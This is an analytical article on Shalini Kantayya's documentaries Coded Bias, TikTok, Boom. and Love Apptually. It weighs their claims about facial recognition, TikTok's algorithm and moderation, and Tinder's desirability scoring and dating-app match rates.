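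This went a little too far, because American laws against discrimination in lending and hiring already applied when software made the decision. But most fields had no check on a system before it went into use, and an FDA for algorithms would supply one. It would be harder to run than the real FDA, because a face-matching system's accuracy depends on the cameras, the watchlist and the confidence threshold, all of which a police force can change after approval.

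A safety test would also not address the argument about liberty, which Kantayya answers separately. When people ask whether facial recognition has good uses, she replies that the real question is "who gets to decide", and that no one who profits from the technology should. On that view, a city council could reject a system that had passed every test.

She also wants research free of corporate influence and more women in the field, where she put their share at 14%. She told Pondering AI that three black women, all graduate students at the time, had found what Microsoft, IBM and Amazon missed. But Raji was an undergraduate, and Timnit Gebru was working at Microsoft Research, part of one of the companies she was testing. Gebru's work there shows that corporate researchers can produce critical research. However, she lost her job at Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks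 of language models, which supports Kantayya's concern about corporate influence.

Kantayya thinks children should learn about data collection when they get their first smartphone, at around ten. She dislikes the word "privacy", which sounds to her like a privilege, and prefers "invasive surveillance". One of her examples is software that she said could judge from dating photographs whether a man was gay with 91% accuracy. That figure came from an easier task, in which the software was given five photographs each of two men, one gay and one straight, and picked the gay man 91% of the time. It would be wrong far more often if used to find gay men in a crowd, where most men are straight. The threat is still real, since a government that punishes homosexuality might not care about false accusations.

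Kantayya doubts that any system without ethics, empathy or compassion is truly intelligent. This is partly a matter of definition, because software can be very capable without caring about anyone. Her point about data is stronger. Amazon built a tool to make hiring fairer, but it learned from the CVs of past applicants, who were mostly men, and marked down CVs that mentioned women's colleges or clubs. Kantayya concluded that the only way to train an algorithm is on the past. Not every algorithm is trained that way, since in 2017 AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. But an employer cannot simulate careers as a computer simulates chess games, so her warning mostly holds for hiring.

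### What became of the June 2020 pauses

In June 2020, two weeks after police in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition. Microsoft said it did not sell the technology to American police departments and would not until Congress passed a law. Kantayya called this a "sea change" that she had never thought possible, though she told Shah, "Perhaps it's only a gesture." She credited the researchers and the protesters. The timing suggests that the protests were decisive, since *Gender Shades* had been out for more than two years.

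The companies have kept their promises in a narrow sense. Amazon made its pause indefinite in 2021, and Microsoft withdrew its gender-guessing tool in 2022. IBM, however, took a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics platform for the British government that includes face matching for police and immigration officers, which IBM said was not general-purpose software. Amazon's pause did not cover armies, and leaked documents indicate that an Israeli military unit uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians for analysis with Rekognition in early 2024, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. Amazon said it could not see what its customers were doing. Police forces could still buy from specialists such as Clearview AI and NEC, which made no such pledges.

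Congress has not passed the law that Microsoft was waiting for. Democrats first proposed a moratorium on federal use in June 2020, and Pramila Jayapal and four colleagues introduced it again in September 2026 (IANS, *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition*, 2026). The bill would require federal agencies to get explicit permission from Congress to use biometric surveillance, according to Kimery's *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (2026). States would have to pass matching bans to keep certain grants. Immigration agents have been using a phone app to identify people in the street since 2025. Mills's *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (2026) reports that in 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union filed two more lawsuits over wrongful arrests.

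Local governments have done more, though not always permanently. San Francisco banned police use of facial recognition in 2019, while New Orleans adopted a ban in 2020 and loosened it two years later. Lawmakers have recently turned to shops. Erie County, New York, which includes Buffalo, banned businesses from using the technology in May 2026 after a disclosure by the supermarket chain Wegmans (Maung, 2026, *Erie County, New York, bans businesses from using facial recognition*). New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has endorsed a similar bill for the city, according to the campaign group S.T.O.P.

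Britain has moved furthest from what Kantayya hoped. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. Kantayya had raised the same question of who decides, but police forces responded to the ruling by writing clearer rules and continuing to use the technology. In the year to September 2025 the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests. In January 2026 the government announced plans to increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50.

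The police can now say that the cameras work. The Metropolitan Police counted only ten false alerts that year. Eight of them involved black people, which is a worrying share, though the sample is very small. Accuracy has improved greatly since officers searched the schoolboy, and surveillance has grown with it, as one would expect from the argument about liberty. Private cameras may add to this surveillance. Amazon brought its Ring Neighbours service to Britain in October 2026, and *When neighbourhood watch becomes a biometric surveillance network* (Sampson, 2026) raised the possibility that community watch groups could become extensions of police surveillance.

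### Release and reception

*Coded Bias* premiered in competition at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2020. Most of its experts are women, and when someone there asked whether this was intentional, Kantayya replied, "I couldn't find any qualified men." She re-edited the film after watching it with audiences and didn't consider it finished until June, when it played at the Human Rights Watch Film Festival in New York. Its cinema release that November was mostly online because of the pandemic, and it took only about $10,000 at the box office. It reached a much larger audience in 2021, when PBS broadcast it in March and Netflix released it worldwide in April.

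The film received nominations for a News and Documentary Emmy (science and technology documentary), an NAACP Image Award and a Critics' Choice award. Kantayya won best director at the Social Impact Media Awards. Rotten Tomatoes counted 52 reviews, all positive. Noel Murray of the Los Angeles Times admired how she broke a huge subject into "small, easily understood morality tales".

Ashley Sosa of Video Librarian was less enthusiastic, giving the film two and a half stars out of five. She found it engaging but noted that it contains little technical detail, which she thought could be a strength or a weakness depending on the viewer. The omission is a weakness where the details affect the argument. Schindel (2020), in *How Artificial Intelligence Becomes Racist*, wrote that every program reflects the prejudices of the people who write it. But Amazon's hiring tool went wrong because it learned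 from old records, so replacing its programmers would not have fixed it.

According to Shalini Kantayya's website, The New York Times named *Coded Bias* one of its "most-loved films over the past 25 years". *WMM Titles Named New York Times's Most Loved of the Past 25 Years*, published by the film's distributor, Women Make Movies, identifies the list as "The Movies We've Loved Since 2000". The newspaper described it as a collection of critics' favourites from each year, as quoted in *The Movies We've Loved Since 2000* (2025), a post by Lynne Sachs, another director on the list. The list was broad enough to include four films from this small distributor. *Coded Bias* did not place in The New York Times' separate list, *The 100 best movies of the 21st century*, which was based on a poll of more than 500 filmmakers, stars and film fans.

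## TikTok, Boom. (2022) and Love Apptually (2026)

Kantayya began her next film, *TikTok, Boom.*, at about the time *Coded Bias* reached Netflix in April 2021. The new film is about the short-video app TikTok, which belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance. She told MovieMaker (2022) that she started using the app that spring and later deleted it because it was so addictive. But in Hammer to Nail's *A Conversation with Shalini Kantayya (LOVE APPTUALLY)* (2026), she said, "I had never used TikTok when I made a film about TikTok." The earlier account is more reliable because she gave it to several interviewers around the time of the premiere. In 2026 she may have meant that she was new to the app when she had the idea for the film.

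Politics also drew her to the subject. President Trump had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, and Kantayya said in Hammer to Nail's *A Conversation with Shalini Kantayya (TIKTOK, BOOM)* (2022) that she thought it bizarre that "a teenage dance app" could cause a dispute between the United States and China. The film took nine months from concept to premiere, with 22 days of shooting in five countries, according to Science & Film's *The Dystopian and Utopian of TikTok in TikTok, Boom* (2022).

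*TikTok, Boom.* mainly follows three young Americans whose lives TikTok changed. They are Feroza Aziz, an Afghan American activist; Spencer X, a beatboxer; and Deja Foxx (KPBS, 2022). Spencer X went from busking on the subway to earning millions. Foxx, who campaigns for reproductive rights, gets abuse on the app but depends on it for her income. A fourth creator, Jason Zhang, works on Douyin, the version of the app that ByteDance runs in China.

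### How TikTok chooses videos

Kantayya explained that TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which chooses and orders the videos a user sees, learns mainly from how long the user watches each video and whether they react to it. It then recommends videos that similar users watched. She added that nobody outside the company knew the details.

In December 2021 The New York Times described a leaked TikTok document with a simplified version of the formula its algorithm uses to score videos. For each video, the algorithm estimates how likely the user is to like it, comment on it and play it, and how long they will watch. It multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results. The real weights remain secret, but suppose a like is worth 10 points and each second of viewing is worth 1. A video with a 10% chance of a like and an expected viewing time of 20 seconds scores 21. One with a 30% chance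 of a like but only 8 seconds of viewing scores 11, so the first video ranks higher even though the user is less likely to like it.

Kantayya worries that such a system gives people more of what they already believe. Ms. Magazine's *Sundance 2022* (2022) found the film persuasive on this point. A later experiment, Dublin City University's *Recommending Toxicity*, gives the worry some support. It recorded what TikTok and YouTube Shorts recommended to test phones. After two to three hours of viewing, 76% of TikTok's recommendations and 78% of YouTube's were problematic or toxic, and most of those were anti-feminist or "alpha male" videos. The test shows how far a feed can narrow, though not how often this happens to ordinary users. TikTok says it mixes in unfamiliar videos to keep feeds varied.

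### Faces, clipboards and children

The film is weakest on data collection. An animation suggests that TikTok watches whether viewers smile and uses this to choose more videos. Engadget's *‘TikTok, Boom’ tries and fails to do the most* (2022) pointed out that there was no evidence for this, and that iPhones and Android phones show an indicator when an app uses the camera. The reviewer suspected that the filmmakers had misread TikTok's privacy policy, which mentioned collecting "faceprints and voiceprints".

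In 2021, ByteDance agreed to pay $92 million to settle lawsuits that accused it of, among other things, extracting facial data from users' videos without proper consent. It denied wrongdoing. The facial data claims concerned the videos people made, not their expressions while watching.

Better evidence was available in TikTok's policy, which allowed it to record the rhythm of users' typing, and in its app's repeated reading of phones' clipboards, which can hold passwords. TikTok stopped the clipboard reading in 2020 and said the feature was there to detect spam.

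Kantayya was most concerned about children. She said in an interview on The Takeaway, a public radio programme, that at one time more than a third of TikTok's audience was under 14. The figure probably comes from company data for July 2020, which put more than a third of daily American users at 14 or younger. Scott Drury, a lawyer in the film, warns that after years of collecting a child's data, a company may know the child better than a parent does.

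Kantayya went too far in saying that the United States had no laws on TikTok. A 1998 law requires companies to get parents' consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. TikTok's predecessor, Musical.ly, paid $5.7 million in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken that law, and the Justice Department sued TikTok over similar allegations in 2024. But the law does not protect teenagers or limit how persuasive a recommendation algorithm may be.

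### Suppressed posts

The best-supported claim in *TikTok, Boom.* is that TikTok hid certain people's videos. Kantayya relied on whistleblowers in Germany and Brazil. In Digital Trends' *TikTok, Boom director on showcasing the pleasures and pitfalls of TikTok* (2022), she described moderation rules crudely translated from Mandarin. The German rules limited the reach of disabled and LGBTQ users, supposedly to protect them from bullies. The Brazilian rules covered people whom moderators considered ugly, overweight or visibly poor.

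Journalists had published both sets of rules by March 2020, and TikTok did not deny that it had once restricted videos on such grounds. It called the approach a blunt early attempt to prevent bullying and said it had stopped. Kantayya said the Brazilian rules told moderators to "ban" ugly people, but the rules mainly kept videos of them out of the recommended feed. This restriction is milder than a ban but harder to notice, because users can still see the video on their own page.

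Her other examples are less clear. POV Magazine's *TikTok Boom Review* (2022) cited the zero hits displayed for George Floyd and Black Lives Matter hashtags as evidence of racial bias. TikTok apologised and blamed a display error that had also affected unrelated words such as "cat". The counter was wrong, since videos with the Black Lives Matter hashtag had drawn more than two billion views. This does not rule out black creators' separate complaint that their own videos suddenly lost viewers.

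Aziz's case is also disputed. In November 2019 she posted what looked like a makeup tutorial and used it to talk about China's detention of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. TikTok locked her out and briefly removed the video. It later apologised for the removal and blamed a moderator's mistake. It said it had blocked her phone because an earlier account of hers had shown a picture of Osama bin Laden, which she had meant as satire. Aziz did not believe the timing was a coincidence. Her suspicion was reasonable, since leaked guidelines showed that TikTok had previously restricted videos on subjects sensitive to Beijing, but there is no direct proof that it did so in her case.

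### Chinese ownership

In Women and Hollywood's *Sundance 2022 Women Directors* (2022), Kantayya asked whether TikTok was a real security risk or "a victim of Silicon Valley bullies" who resented a Chinese competitor. The film gives reasons for both views. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, warned about TikTok's Chinese origins after he had tried and failed to buy into the business.

Evidence of a real risk grew after the premiere. In June 2022 BuzzFeed News reported on leaked recordings in which TikTok staff said that engineers in China had repeatedly accessed American users' data. That December ByteDance admitted that employees had used the app's data to try to find journalists' sources. Both cases show that a promise to keep the data safe was not enough, though neither shows that TikTok gave American data to the Chinese government, which it has always denied.

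In *Shalini Kantayya on her 2022 Sundance documentary TikTok Boom* (Monsters & Critics, 2022), Kantayya said she wanted oversight of technology companies "regardless of the nationality". Congress instead focused on nationality in a 2024 law that required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to give up control of the app in the United States or lose access to the market. Since January 2026, a new joint venture has controlled the American app's data, moderation and recommendation algorithm. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each own 15%, and ByteDance keeps just under 20%. The change addresses the fear of Chinese control, but Americans still cannot inspect the algorithm.

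### Release and reviews

*TikTok, Boom.* premiered in the U.S. Documentary Competition at Sundance in January 2022. Kantayya's biographies say it was up for the Grand Jury Prize, as was every film in the competition. PBS broadcast it on 24 October 2022, and it received a 2023 News and Documentary Emmy nomination for business and economic documentary, according to ITVS's *TikTok, Boom*.

Reviews were mixed. Owen Gleiberman of Variety, excerpted on Rotten Tomatoes' *TikTok, Boom* page, called the film "a lively, handy TikTok primer" but found it too often superficial. The Playlist's *‘TikTok, Boom’ Review* (2022) complained that it only touched on the app's effects on society. Engadget thought it covered too much and noticed careless errors, such as an on-screen graphic that misspelled Douyin. Nine months was very little time for a film about algorithms, children, censorship and foreign policy.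 Kantayya agreed that the material could have filled a series.

### *Love Apptually* and its support

Kantayya spent about three years on *Love Apptually*, a documentary about dating apps. It had its world premiere at the Hot Docs festival in Toronto in April 2026, and Shalini Kantayya's website expects a release in 2027. DC/DOX's *Love Apptually*, a page from a Washington festival that showed it in June, calls it the last film in a trilogy with *Coded Bias* and *TikTok, Boom.*

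During these years, Kantayya was an artist fellow at the film company Concordia Studio and, in 2024, took part in Sundance's Momentum programme. WMM (2026), the distributor of *Coded Bias*, lists *Love Apptually* among the films it has supported. Kantayya has also directed for the PBS science series NOVA and for YouTube Originals. Her biographies do not give titles or dates for this work, but they already mentioned it in January 2022, so it came before *Love Apptually*.

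Kantayya had barely used dating apps, but she was interested in how they had changed life in New York, where she likes talking to strangers. Through a casting call, she found Jerry Allen Carnegie, a romantic who was on five apps at once. Another storyline follows Heda and Alex, who met on Nevermet, a virtual-reality app where people talk through avatars. Kantayya heard that they were about to meet in person for the first time and persuaded them to wait a day so she could assemble a crew.

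The lead is Judith Duportail, a French journalist whose work Kantayya came across while researching *Coded Bias*. Kantayya planned to use her only as an expert, but changed her mind because Duportail had been an enthusiastic Tinder user before she investigated the company.

### Duportail's 800 pages

On 3 March 2017 Duportail asked Tinder for all the personal data it held on her. European law already gave people a right to see such records, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) strengthened that right a year later. *ENDitorial* (2017), published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says that Duportail still needed help from a lawyer, a privacy expert and Norwegian consumer advocates, and that friends of hers who were not journalists had less success.

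The 800 pages she received included her Facebook likes, photographs from an Instagram account she had deleted, the number of times she had opened Tinder, and when and where she had held conversations. They did not include her "desirability score", Tinder's rating of how attractive other users found her. *LOVE APPTUALLY* (Reed, 2026) states that she obtained this score too, but EDRi reported at the time that Tinder had withheld it.

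Kantayya said that she films in Europe because American journalists cannot get this kind of information. This was largely true when Duportail requested her data. California has since given its residents a similar right, and Tinder now lets users download much of their own data. But a file of messages and swipes does not show how the company ranks people, which is what Duportail most wanted to know.

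### The desirability score

The score's existence was already public in 2017. Sean Rad, then Tinder's chief executive, had told Fast Company about it the year before, according to The Next Web's *Tinder is secretly scoring your desirability and picking matches* (2016). Rad called it an Elo score, after the chess rating system, and said it depended on more than how many people liked a profile by swiping right.

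An Elo score rises more after a win against a highly rated opponent than against a weak one. The standard formula first calculates an expected result:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The rating changes by K × (result − E), where K sets how large the change can be.

Suppose a dating app uses this formula with K = 32 and treats a like as a win. A profile rated 1200 has an expected result of 0.5 against another 1200 profile, so it gains 16 points if that person likes it and loses 16 if they reject it. Against a 1600 profile, the expected result is only about 0.09, so a like adds about 29 points and a rejection subtracts about 3.

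In Kantayya's rough explanation, matching with a less desirable person lowers the score. In chess, a win never lowers a player's rating, although beating a weak player adds very little. Tinder has not published its formula, so its score may have worked differently. Engadget's *Tinder ditches its hidden desirability scores* (2019) quotes a Tinder executive who confirmed the main idea, saying in a comparison with the video game Warcraft that users gained more points from high-scoring people.

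Tinder now calls Elo "old news" and says it no longer relies on the score. It favours people who are active at the same time and live nearby, and it looks at their interests and photographs. It also adjusts what users see according to how often people like or reject each profile, so popularity can still affect who appears. Tinder says it does not track ethnicity or social status, but its use of "similar photos" could still reproduce users' racial preferences. There is no public test of whether it does.

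### Claims about personal data

POV Magazine's *Love Apptually Review* (2026) concludes from the film that dating apps sell advertisers their users' HIV status and estimated IQ. The IQ claim probably comes from a Tinder patent. According to AI Equality Toolbox's *The social impact of development practices on dating*, Jessica Pidoux studied the patent for her doctorate and found that it describes scoring people's attractiveness and intelligence. A patent describes what a company could build, so it does not show that Tinder estimated anyone's IQ or sold the estimates.

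The HIV claim concerns Grindr, an app for gay, bisexual and transgender people. Corrado (2026) writes in *#HotDocs26 Review* that Grindr sold users' HIV status. In 2018 researchers found that Grindr had shared it with two companies that helped test and improve the app. Grindr denied selling the data and stopped sharing it. Norway later fined the company for passing other personal details, including users' locations, to advertisers. The review exaggerates, but what Grindr did was still serious, because in some countries just using the app can put someone in danger.

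### Why men get so few matches

Kantayya called one of Duportail's findings "groundbreaking": heterosexual women have an average success rate of 55% on dating apps, and heterosexual men 2%. The numbers probably come from a project by Duportail and the data journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril. According to Journalismfund Europe, which gave them €7,600 in 2018, volunteers at a "data donation" night logged in through a special website that collected the profiles a dating app recommended to them. Each picture came with a success rate, and the journalists averaged these rates by gender. Men received a like about once in every 50 swipes, and women about half the time.

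These figures are for likes rather than matches, which require both people to like each other. The fund does not name the app or say how many people took part, and the volunteers may not have been typical users. The exact figures are therefore weak evidence, but other research has found a similar gap.

Tyson, Perta and colleagues created 14 test profiles in London and New York for *A First Look at User Activity on Tinder* (2016) and used software to like everyone within 100 miles. *The Bold Italic* reported figures from people who had uploaded their Tinder records to a statistics website.

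| Source | What it measured | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalismfund Europe | Likes received per swipe | about 50% | 2% |
| Tyson and colleagues | Matches per like sent, test profiles | 10.5% | 0.6% |
| The Bold Italic | Median matches per like sent | 36% | 1.8% |

Even 0.6% overstates the match rate for men looking for women, because 86% of the male profiles' matches came from other men. The researchers noted that their rates were minimums, since some of the people they liked may never have seen the test profiles. Better profiles got many more matches. One male volunteer matched with 0.3% of the people he liked when he had one photograph, and with 2% when he had three.

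Men as a group get as many heterosexual matches as women, even when their match rate is lower, because each match involves one man and one woman. If men send 5,000 likes, women send 250 and the result is 90 matches, the men's rate is 1.8% and the women's is 36%, but each group has 90 matches. Women get more matches per person where men outnumber them, as they do on many apps.

Kantayya suggested that companies had "rigged the system" by hiding men who do not pay. Tinder does let users pay to have more people see their profiles. But hiding a man's profile would reduce his likes without necessarily changing the share of viewers who like him, which the 2% appears to measure. Tyson and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, in which men who rarely match start liking almost everyone, and women who match with almost everyone become more selective, which makes men's chances even worse. An app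 could profit from that cycle even if it had not designed it.

The film also connects men's frustration to online misogyny. Duportail found that men who searched for advice on getting no matches soon met content that blamed women. This is plausible, and the Dublin experiment shows how quickly a video feed could lead someone further into such content. It is much harder to show that dating apps caused the incel movement. Online groups of resentful single men existed before Tinder launched in 2012, and MEL Magazine's *Tinder Isn’t Why We Have Incels* rejects the theory outright. Reed thought Tinder was a factor but doubted that it deserved all the blame. New Statesman (2020) found that such men already share unverified match statistics to console themselves, so the film's 55% and 2% figures could easily feed the resentment it is meant to explain.

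### From dating apps to AI companions

Festival reviews were mostly favourable. In The Seats' *Hot Docs 2026* (2026) called the film fascinating but thought the virtual-reality storyline fitted poorly and took time from the investigation of algorithms. But the storyline complicates the film's argument. Reed noticed that Nevermet encouraged Heda and Alex to have real conversations, so at least one app in the film helps two people get to know each other.

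Kantayya's main concern in 2026 was that ranking systems have hidden values. Someone may go to an app looking for kindness while its algorithm favours looks or popularity, and that person cannot tell whether other people rejected them or never saw them. She said black women had told her they got no matches in the United States but did in Denmark. An algorithm might explain the difference, but so might the preferences of the men in each country, and the women had no way to find out. Her argument is strongest when it concerns what users cannot find out, because it does not then depend on proving that Tinder still uses any particular score.

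She also described dating apps as "sort of a gateway drug to AI companions", chatbots that act as friends or partners. She gave no evidence that people move from one to the other, and the two feel very different to use, since dating apps involve constant rejection while a companion is always available and agreeable. If people do move from dating apps to companions, it may be because they are tired of being rejected.

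After three films about technology, Kantayya concluded that "our imperfections and our flaws" make people human. She expected AI to contain the sum of human intellect soon, and said that "all we'll have is our hearts". Software makes mistakes too, so imperfection alone cannot separate people from machines. Her point works better as a warning about relationships. Another person can disagree, lose interest or say no, and someone used to an AI companion that never does may find other people harder to live with.
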